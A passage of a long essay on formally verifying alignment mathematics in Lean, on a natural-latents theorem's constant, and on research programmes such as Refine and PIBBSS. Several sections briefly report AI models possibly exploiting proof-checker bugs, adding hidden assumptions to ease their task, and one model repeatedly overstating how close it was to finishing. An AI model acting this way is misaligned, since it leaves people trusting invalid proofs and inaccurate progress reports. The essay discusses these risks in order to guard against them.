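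Lean would not have accepted the proof of the lemma that failed in 2025. The proof swapped one measure of distance for another, relying on an approximation. Wentworth and Lorell would have had to prove in Lean that the approximation was good enough for every distribution the lemma covered, which was false.

A proof that Lean accepts can still depend on something unproved. A user can mark a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Lean's developers therefore advise readers to print the list of axioms behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard: equivalent statements are equal, related objects become equal once one decides to treat them as the same, and one can always choose an element from a non-empty collection. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

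The security company Trail of Bits found a good example, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The short fake proof uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If someone asks for one byte from a position far beyond the end, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could then prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and anything follows from a contradiction. The editor displayed its usual blue ticks, but anyone who printed the list of axioms would have seen a warning in the fourth entry, which allowed the proof to trust compiled code.

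The kernel can also have bugs. On 28 July 2026, two weeks before Lorell's post, Lean's developers (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting any theorem, even a false one. Ramana Kumar discovered it. He is probably the Kumar who wrote, with Fallenstein, one of the papers Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. Another kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Nobody would write such a proof by accident, but Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. This seems sensible, because a model may exploit a bug to get its proof to compile, even if nobody asked it to.

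For these cases they recommend Lean's *Comparator*, a stricter tool they built to support contests in which language models submit proofs. A reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation from the rest of the computer, confirms that it proves the same statement from the permitted axioms, and checks it again with the kernel. Comparator did not catch the July bug either, because it relies on the kernel.

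The reader also has to make sure the theorem's statement is right. In December 2025 Jason Rute warned in the Lean community's chat that inconsistent conditions placed before a theorem could make a worthless proof look believable, though he said this had been rare so far (Rute, 2025). Suppose someone states a theorem about latents whose errors are all below zero. These errors are KL divergences, which are never negative, so no such latents exist. Any claim about all of them is therefore true, and the kernel would be right to accept a proof of it.

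### A constant of 1771

The new theorem covers any two observables X and Y with finitely many values each. There is a function Γ of the two such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C is the same for all observables, however large. The Lean proof establishes the inequality with C = 1771. Lorell didn't try to explain where that number comes from, and he expected to replace it soon. In his tests, the worst ratio he kept finding was about 1.838.

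The theorem resolves the question behind the 2025 bounty. If a sequence of systems has stochastic latents whose errors shrink to zero, then the errors of the best deterministic latents shrink at least proportionally. Gillen and Harwood had correctly expected the conjecture to be true.

The constant 1771 is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, but the bounty asked about the largest error, and converting from one to the other multiplies the constant by up to three. If each stochastic error is at most ε, the theorem guarantees deterministic errors of at most 5313ε, whereas Wentworth and Lorell had wanted 2ε or 3ε.

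For the coin of unknown bias from the first section, with two batches of a thousand flips, the bias mediates perfectly and has redundancy errors of about half a bit each, so its total stochastic error is about 1 bit. (The bias has infinitely many possible values, but fine rounding hardly changes these figures.) The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 1771 bits. But a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits, which is all the information the batches share, and the majority outcome of the first batch has an error of about 3.0 bits. The theorem would be informative in this example only if C were below 3.

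The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find Γ either. Since X and Y have finitely many values, one could in principle try every way of grouping their combinations, but the number of groupings rises from 15 when each has two values to about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ when each has ten. A constructive proof, which Lorell said he would very much like, might provide a faster way.

### A statement written before the proof

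One reader asked a team of language models to look for tricks in the proof and to compare its formal statement with the theorem Lorell described. The models found nothing wrong. Another reader doubted that the check was independent, because a model that reads text written by a cheating model might start cheating too, without any plan to collude.

A third reader worried that the proof might not establish the intended statement, having seen people prove something other than what they meant to, even with short, comprehensible proofs. A commenter could answer this, having formalised the same conjecture independently and without AI before Lorell's post appeared. That version now had a proof too, which used Lorell's files and a small amount of extra code to connect the two formalisations. The commenter had also run the proof through Comparator and said that this removed any need to trust the AI's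 output.

This is a much better check than a second opinion from a model. If the AI-written version had contained a hidden assumption, the connecting code could not have proved the commenter's version unless it supplied that assumption. This was a real danger, because the commenter had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier. The commenter and Lorell could still have misread the definition of a natural latent in the same way, but that is unlikely with a definition this short.

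To do this, the commenter had to know exactly what the conjecture meant, but didn't have to follow any of the proof or judge whether the conjecture was worth proving. Gillen and Harwood had followed every line of the 2025 proof and still accepted a false step.

Another reader had already attempted the whole task with Fable, one of Anthropic's models. After about two weeks of prompting in the background, the model produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. The reader asked it to formalise the argument, and for a week it kept replying that it needed only a couple more sessions. By then it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader gave up, unable to tell how much of the proof was valid. Other readers would have had the same difficulty with a claimed proof in prose.

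### From 1771 to 96

Soon after the post, a reader used Fable to reduce the constant to 698. Another reader's copy of Claude rebuilt the project and found that it relied only on the three standard axioms. It also noticed that the new file proved the bound of 698 for an intermediate quantity, while the main theorems that other people would import still had 1771. Both bounds were correct, but anyone who cited the main theorems for the smaller number would have been wrong.

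A later contributor lowered the constant to 96, the lowest in the discussion, and was optimistic about reaching single digits. With a constant of 96, the guarantee for the two batches of coin flips is still weaker than what the latent that never changes achieves. Another reader opened a prediction market on how low the constant would be by the end of September, with two extra weeks for people to verify the proofs.

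A reader who had doubted that 1.838 was the true value also posted a Lean project with a lower bound of 1.948. This means that for some pair of observables, the best deterministic latent has at least about 1.948 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Lorell's tests and the searches by Gillen and Harwood had not found such a pair. If both Lean results are right, the best possible constant is between 1.948 and 96.

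A contest for the best constant would still need a human judge. Comparator lets a challenger leave a definition, such as the value of C, for the solver to fill in. Because Lorell's proof established that some constant works, a solver could define C as the smallest constant that works and prove the theorem for it in a few lines. The kernel would accept this proof even though it wouldn't show whether C was 2 or 96. Lean's developers give a similar example with the Riemann hypothesis and require an additional check of every definition a solver supplies.

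### A stronger version that is false

One reader disliked that the theorem adds the errors together, because a deterministic latent's smaller mediation error can then offset its larger redundancy error. The reader proposed setting a limit on the mediation error and then bounding the deterministic latent's redundancy error by a multiple of the stochastic latent's redundancy error.

Another reader said the mathematics was beyond them but posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let X be a fair coin, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.1. X and Y share 0.531 bits of information. The stochastic latent reveals X one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. It leaves 99% of the shared information unexplained, so its mediation error is 0.526 bits, but its redundancy error is about 0.0047 bits because it almost never reveals anything. A deterministic latent must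 have a mediation error no higher than 0.526 bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals X one time in a hundred | 0.526 | 0.0047 | Yes (sets the limit) |
| Never changes | 0.531 | 0 | No |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | Yes |

No other deterministic latent does better than the copy of X. The four combinations of X and Y can be arranged in a square, with X giving the row and Y the column. A deterministic latent gives each corner a label. Whenever two corners in the same row or column have different labels, someone who knows that row or column is still unsure of the label, which adds 0.234 bits to the redundancy error. If the label changes as we go around the square, it must change again before we return to the starting corner. Every deterministic latent that isn't constant therefore has an error of at least two times 0.234, or about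 0.469 bits.

The deterministic redundancy error is therefore 100 times the stochastic one. If the latent reveals X one time in a million, the ratio is a million, so no constant multiple of the stochastic error bounds the deterministic error in every case.

The failure depends on enforcing the limit exactly. If we allow 0.0053 extra bits of mediation error, the constant latent qualifies and has no redundancy error. A stochastic latent can mix two options in any proportion by random draw, while a deterministic latent must use one of them. Adding the errors avoids the problem, because the stochastic latent's total error is 0.530 bits, which is more than the copy's 0.469.

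An AI system supplied the counterexample, and someone who couldn't assess it passed it on. The reader who had proposed the stronger version agreed that it was false and turned to a weaker one. The calculation is short enough for anyone who knows some information theory to check.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A reader working mainly with GPT-5.6 produced a Lean proof about natural latents for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. The reader had looked over the formal definitions and statements and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that the theorem was about a different redundancy condition from the intended one.

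The intended condition was that the latent could be recovered from each observable alone. The formal version required only that the latent could be recovered when any single observable was missing. With two observables, these conditions are the same, because removing one leaves the other. They differ only with three or more, so someone used to the original theorem could easily overlook the difference.

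An invented example shows the difference. Two bits record fair coin flips, a third records whether they match, and the latent is all three bits together. Any two bits determine the third, so the latent meets the weaker condition exactly. It also mediates exactly, because knowing the latent fixes every bit. But knowing only one bit leaves one bit of uncertainty about the latent, so it fails the stronger condition. No latent can meet the stronger condition here and also mediate. Any two of the bits are independent, so a latent that each bit alone determines has to be constant, and a constant leaves the one bit of dependence among the three bits unexplained. A theorem that guarantees a latent of the weaker kind therefore needn't provide anything close to the stronger kind.

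The kernel had correctly accepted the proof, and running Comparator with the same misread statement wouldn't have helped. Finding the mismatch took a person who remembered what the theorem was for. The reader later updated the project with proofs for both conditions and all the intermediate ones. Someone who had worked through the thousand-flip example in the first section, which depends on the same difference, would have had a good chance of spotting the mismatch in Lean.

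### The price of formal proof

In his 2025 retrospective on the first Dovetail fellowship, Altair described trying to pay contractors to write two existing results in Lean, the Good Regulator Theorem and the internal model principle. The second, from control theory, is about when a controller must contain a model of what it has to counteract. Many people were interested, but he soon concluded that the work would probably cost far more than it was worth. He still very much wanted it done and asked readers to persuade him that someone could do it for a reasonable price.

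Formalisation has since become much easier. In January 2026, Freer's *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* described a project that produced about 43,500 lines of Lean and 667 theorems and lemmas in just under three months, with extensive help from Claude and GPT models. De Finetti's theorem is close to the coin example. Under the theorem, an endless sequence of observations whose order doesn't matter can always be treated as independent given some hidden quantity, as coin flips are given the bias. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the history kept by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Trail of Bits put its length at 13 million lines.

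None of these people has said what the models cost to run, so we can't compare that with the quotes Altair was considering. Lorell's proof also took a month of a specialist's attention, and the reader who tried the same thing with Fable got nothing usable. But Altair's two theorems already have proofs on paper, which makes them easier problems than a conjecture that the people who posed it had failed to prove for more than a year.

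Formalising the Good Regulator Theorem in Lean would require writing down Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, which would make it easier to notice that constant functions satisfy it. Readers would still have to decide whether a regulator that always does the same thing should be called a model, so formalisation wouldn't end the disagreement about the theorem.

### Infra-Bayesianism in Lean

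There appears to be no public Lean version of infra-Bayesianism. The closest alignment theory that has one seems to be debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a less capable judge. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the correctness of a debate protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023.

Infra-Bayesian proofs are still written in prose, including the recent ones in the proof section to an introduction to credal sets, which expands some arguments from Kosoy and Appel's original posts. One of these proofs shows why a computer check might be useful. It concerns a sequence of policies that agree with a target policy for longer and longer, and the set of distributions over histories that each policy produces. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ below 1, so two histories that agree up to time T are at most γᵀ apart.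 With γ = 0.9 and T = 100, that is less than 0.00003. Each distribution in the set therefore approaches the corresponding distribution for the target policy.

The proof then concludes that the whole set approaches the target set. This doesn't follow in general, because at every stage some members of an infinite set may still be far from the target. It works here because the same limit of γᵀ applies to every distribution in the set. The prose doesn't point this out, and some readers will accept the step without noticing it. In Lean, the person writing the proof would have to state the common limit.

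Freer's project also deals with infinite sequences, so they are not an obstacle in principle. Building a library of definitions for infradistributions, their updates and regret would probably be harder. If somebody did this, other researchers could rely on the theorems without fully understanding the original posts, which very few people do. That might be worth more for infra-Bayesianism than for natural latents, where a computer can search small cases for counterexamples.

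Matolcsi's objection about the hot stove would remain even after Lean accepted the regret bounds, because he never claimed that they were false. He and Kosoy would still disagree about how much to worry.

### What readers are still needed for

Lorell's first commenter asked why such a simple-sounding conjecture was so hard to prove. Perhaps mathematicians lack an intermediate theory that would make the proof short, and the long proof might contain hints of it. Or perhaps the conjecture is artificial, and a more natural one would be easier to prove. Lorell had no idea which explanation was right, but hoped a simpler proof would help.

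He thought the size of the constant mattered for the same reason. If the best constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably goes through steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true. The reader who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. So far, people know from the machine-checked proof that the theorem is true, but they still can't use the proof to improve their intuitions about latents.

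Readers also disagree about how much the theorem matters. Wentworth and Lorell called it "foundational" in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, their 2025 post with the failed proof. A reader who used a great many tokens on the problem in 2026 didn't think it was particularly important to the wider agenda, and kept going because they enjoyed the challenge. A tempting, well-defined problem can attract a lot of effort that might be better spent on the definitions, and this will probably get worse as proofs become easier to produce.

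They also change what we can infer about people. The scale in the first section treats proofs and counterexamples as good evidence that someone can check a formalism, which was true when Parker and Garrod were learning infra-Bayesianism in 2022. But someone who said the mathematics was beyond them has now posted a counterexample. It refutes the claim, but it isn't evidence that the person who posted it could have found the flaw. Anyone using solutions to Appel's exercises, or to the admission problems for Kosoy's stream, to judge a person's ability would now also need to talk to that person about their solution.

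Checking the steps of a proof is therefore becoming a less scarce skill, at least for results that somebody formalises. People still have to work out whether the formal statement matches the idea, why the result holds, and whether it was worth proving. A mentor could test trainees on this by giving them the first version of the theorem for many observables, with its valid proof, and asking what is wrong with the theorem.

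## Refine, PIBBSS and readers who bring their own training

A trainee who notices that a theorem is about the wrong thing may still have learned from a mentor what the right thing is. The alternative is to recruit people who formed their habits of thought elsewhere. Two programmes, Refine and PIBBSS, have tried this, and some readers have come to infra-Bayesianism without being recruited.

### Refine

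Refine was a three-month programme at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Its founder, Adam Shimi, had written the first outside guide to infra-Bayesianism. He thought AI Safety Camp and MATS mostly placed people under established researchers, and he wanted to help people start their own research directions. He hoped for more researchers like Wentworth and Kosoy, each with a radically different agenda. He thought experience in alignment could help an applicant, but could also be a problem if it brought too strong a commitment to one way of seeing things.

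Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* gives some reasons why there were so few such people. Newcomers believed they had to master mathematics and philosophy, although a lot of good work uses only the basics of both. They also had trouble getting feedback, because it comes mainly from other researchers and they usually didn't know any.

The programme ran from August to October 2022, and Conjecture covered the participants' stipends, travel and housing with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment research makes progress, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Shimi was the only mentor. He hoped that, as a generalist, he could see the value and the problems in almost any approach without drawing people into an agenda of his own.

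Of the five participants, two already had a lot of contact with the field, two had thought hard about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Five established researchers, including Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to look at some of the results and say whether they found them exciting. They were well placed to recognise a known dead end, but they were least likely to find an approach exciting if it rejected their premises.

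In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its own target. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but neither was radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The participants had published about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants now understood the problem deeply, though he also received negative feedback.

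Shimi mainly blamed recruitment. He had advertised on the websites and chat servers of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so the applicants were alike in many ways and he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have set more exercises and had participants look for flaws in models of alignment from the start. Instead they mostly discussed his ideas about research and got feedback on theirs.

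A score of 0 out of 5 is hard to interpret without a comparison. When a commenter asked how many conceptual researchers other programmes had produced, Shimi knew of no statistics. Few programmes of any kind produce founders of new research agendas in three months.

He cancelled any further cohorts, partly because he had come to doubt the programme's aim. He felt that training people who might later work out what alignment required was a way of leaving the hard question to the next generation. He also thought MATS was doing well, and had passed on some of his lessons to its organisers. A participant in the 2021–22 MATS pilot commented that it had been more open-ended than later rounds, which were closer to apprenticeships.

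If Refine had succeeded completely, it would have made the shortage of readers worse, at least at first, because each new agenda starts with one person who understands it, and someone else has to learn it well enough to check it.

### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruits people already trained in a discipline. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers, typically with at least a doctorate, with mentors from AI alignment. The third round, in 2024, brought fellows to London for three months. One came from biomedical research, and another was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. Shimi thought PIBBSS had recruited a more varied group than Refine but, like Refine, had trouble attracting social scientists.

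In its 2024 retrospective, PIBBSS reported that its fellows were more senior on average than the previous year's and that their work was closer to publication. It attributed the more complete results to their seniority. Altair, by contrast, had turned away some Dovetail applicants because they were too advanced for him to help. Six of eight PIBBSS mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, but they were rating projects they had supervised themselves.

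None of the twelve project descriptions mentions infra-Bayesianism or natural latents. The closest project is probably Magdalena Wache's work on factored space models, a mathematical account of causality between levels of abstraction. PIBBSS praised her for making the ideas easier to follow without losing rigour. Outside the programme, Dovetail's first fellows later chose a paper on these models for their reading group.

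Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory to describe Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. It uses algebraic geometry to calculate how well such a model does as the data grows. The result depends on both the number of parameters and the shape of the set of best-fitting parameter settings.

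The central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data after averaging over its prior. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) sets out what was known about it. For n observations there is a term proportional to n, followed by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m come from the geometry. When *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) appeared, the statisticians who wrote it knew of no successful work on higher-order approximations in the cases that matter in statistics. Liokumovich derived constant and higher-order terms. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for choosing a prior, to singular models.

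An invented example shows why these terms might matter. A model predicts measurements with mean a × b and variance 1, where a and b are each uniform between 0 and 1 under the prior, and the true mean is 0. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so no amount of data can determine both parameters. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Ignoring random variation in the data, we can calculate the model's penalty relative to the truth by integration.

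| Penalty after 1000 measurements | Value |
|---|---|
| λ log n − (m − 1) log log n | 1.52 |
| The same with the constant term added | 1.99 |
| Exact | 1.82 |

An ordinary model with two parameters would have a leading penalty of log n, or 6.9. The singular formula is much closer but still off by 0.3. The constant overshoots, and the remaining error shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n, so the next term is useful even with a lot of data. Anyone who can compute an integral can test a proposed formula on a case like this.

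Outside readers are easier to find when a theory has an established literature, because some people have already learned the background for other reasons. They can judge a new result without asking the person who proved it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) cites eight later introductions and developments alongside Watanabe's theorems, so a short appendix can cover the necessary background. Kosoy's first readers had to rely on one series of posts and a chat server.

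But a new term in the free energy doesn't show how much a theory of Bayesian learning applies to neural networks, which developers train by other methods. Liokumovich accepted Watanabe's framework and extended it, as an apprentice might have done. His advantage was that he already had an academic position, so his career didn't depend on anyone in alignment liking the result.

PIBBSS planned another fellowship for 2025, with more research support and a better balance between technical and theoretical work. It has also run a research residency with Iliad, which is known for its conferences on the mathematics of alignment. Gillen and Chiang's comparison of natural latents with condensation came out of that residency.

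### How Wyeth reached the worst case

Cole Wyeth, a student at the University of Waterloo, reached a worst-case rule like Kosoy's while working on a different problem with Marcus Hutter. Hutter invented AIXI, the ideal agent that Matolcsi had compared with infra-Bayesian ones. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. A semimeasure is a generalised probability that allows for this shortfall.

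Some researchers treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth thought this interpretation was strained. A program can stop making predictions at a point unrelated to danger, and AIXI could expect its own hardware to break without expecting its observations to end.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat the missing probability as unallocated. They consider every ordinary distribution that divides it among the possible continuations, and value a policy at its lowest expected utility across these distributions. They calculate this with the Choquet integral, an established tool in imprecise probability. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the result equals the standard value that AIXI maximises, because in the worst continuation every later reward is zero, which gives the same total as stopping.

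One of their examples shows what happens when zero is not a possible reward. On each turn the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2. Each risky action removes half of the remaining probability before the reward arrives. The reward on turn t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ.

| What happens to the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
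| The agent dies | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst continuation, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst continuation, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter give the first row and point out that the risky policy has a higher value under the Choquet integral. The other figures follow by direct calculation. An agent that treats missing probability as death plays safe. An agent that plans for the worst continuation takes the risk if every possible reward is at least 1, but plays safe if a reward of 0 is also allowed, even if the environment never gives it.

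The Choquet integral also has the technical advantage that, if the utility function is suitable, a computer can approximate the agent's value from below as closely as we like. With the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative.

The link to infra-Bayesianism goes beyond the shared worst-case rule. The Choquet integral of a mixture of semimeasures is the weighted average of their separate integrals. AIXI's mixture therefore behaves like a prior over sets of distributions, with one set for each program, and an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior of the same kind. But once one of AIXI's programs stops predicting, it can't start again, so Kosoy's hypothesis about the even-numbered bits, which leaves every odd bit open, doesn't fit this form. Wyeth's note on the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, describes it as probably relevant to infra-Bayesianism but "much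 shallower".

Wyeth spent months developing an integral for semimeasures before he learned that it already existed. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025), he says he had re-proved some 70-year-old results for his special case. An apprentice could have asked a mentor and saved the time. But Wyeth's reason for using sets of distributions didn't come from Kosoy, which is some evidence that using them isn't just one group's preference.

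In the same post he remained doubtful about planning for the worst, saying he was not a big fan of imprecise probability and saw no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism. He did find a possible technical reason. A short program can wait for a particular history and then produce the worst possible continuation, and AIXI gives short programs a lot of weight. But a short program can also produce the best continuation, so this might equally support a rule that considers both extremes. By December 2025 he was describing the paper as one line of evidence that might make pessimism natural.

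Wyeth also discussed normalisation, which gives the missing probability to the programs that are still predicting. Solomonoff induction can learn some bits of a sequence even if an adversary chooses others, but only if it is normalised. Matolcsi had cited what appears to be the same result against Kosoy's example of the even bits. If it is the same result, his objection holds only for the normalised version.

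Wyeth and Hutter thank Kosoy for helpful discussions about imprecise probability and cite her paper with Appel on robust decision-making. Wyeth linked to her argument for pessimism but said he still didn't understand her framework or notation very well. A commenter on his post defended pessimism differently, arguing that an agent can't steer anything it knows nothing about, so those parts of the world will turn out about average, which is worse than what the agent could have arranged. This is a reason to expect average results, but not to plan for the worst ones.

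Wyeth could therefore question a premise of infra-Bayesianism without having learned the theory from its authors, but he hadn't checked any of its theorems. To check them, he would have had to learn the notation, which his own problem didn't require.

### A post that readers voted down

In July 2025 a LessWrong user called tailcalled published *Against Infrabayesianism*. LessWrong's index of posts on the theory lists it as a one-minute read with a score of −15 and four comments. The score shows that readers disliked the post, but it doesn't show that anyone refuted it. Matolcsi's critical review, a 29-minute read, has 109 points in the same index, so readers don't reject all criticism of the theory. Readers could also see from the review's detail how closely he had studied the theory.

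Outsiders who do careful work may get no written response. Wyeth's note announcing his finished paper has 25 points in the index and no comments.

### Why an outsider would bother

At Dovetail's 2026 rate of £30 an hour, paying one outsider for the 200 hours that Parker and Garrod each needed to learn infra-Bayesianism would cost £6,000. The bigger obstacle is probably that specialists would have to put their own research aside to read this work, unless it bears on a question they already have. Wyeth took up semimeasures because of such a question, and PIBBSS says Liokumovich found a subject suited to his interests and expertise.

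Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, tries to reduce this burden by arranging open problems by mathematical field, so that readers can turn straight to their own. He wants each problem to be accessible to a working mathematician with no experience in AI safety. One problem concerns a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate. A version by Andrew Critch searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, and Levine asks how large that limit must be for two copies to cooperate.

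Part of the problem is to show that a particular proof system meets a condition that Critch's theorem requires. A logician could do this without knowing anything about AI, and would be checking existing work in the process. Levine also suggests a smaller first step of programming the proof search for two simple agents and recording the shortest limit at which they cooperate.

A problem like this is quick to learn because someone has already chosen the definitions. A logician can solve it without asking whether proofs about source code are a good model of how AI systems will cooperate. Judging that would require reading well beyond the problem, and a mathematics department is unlikely to give much credit for that work.
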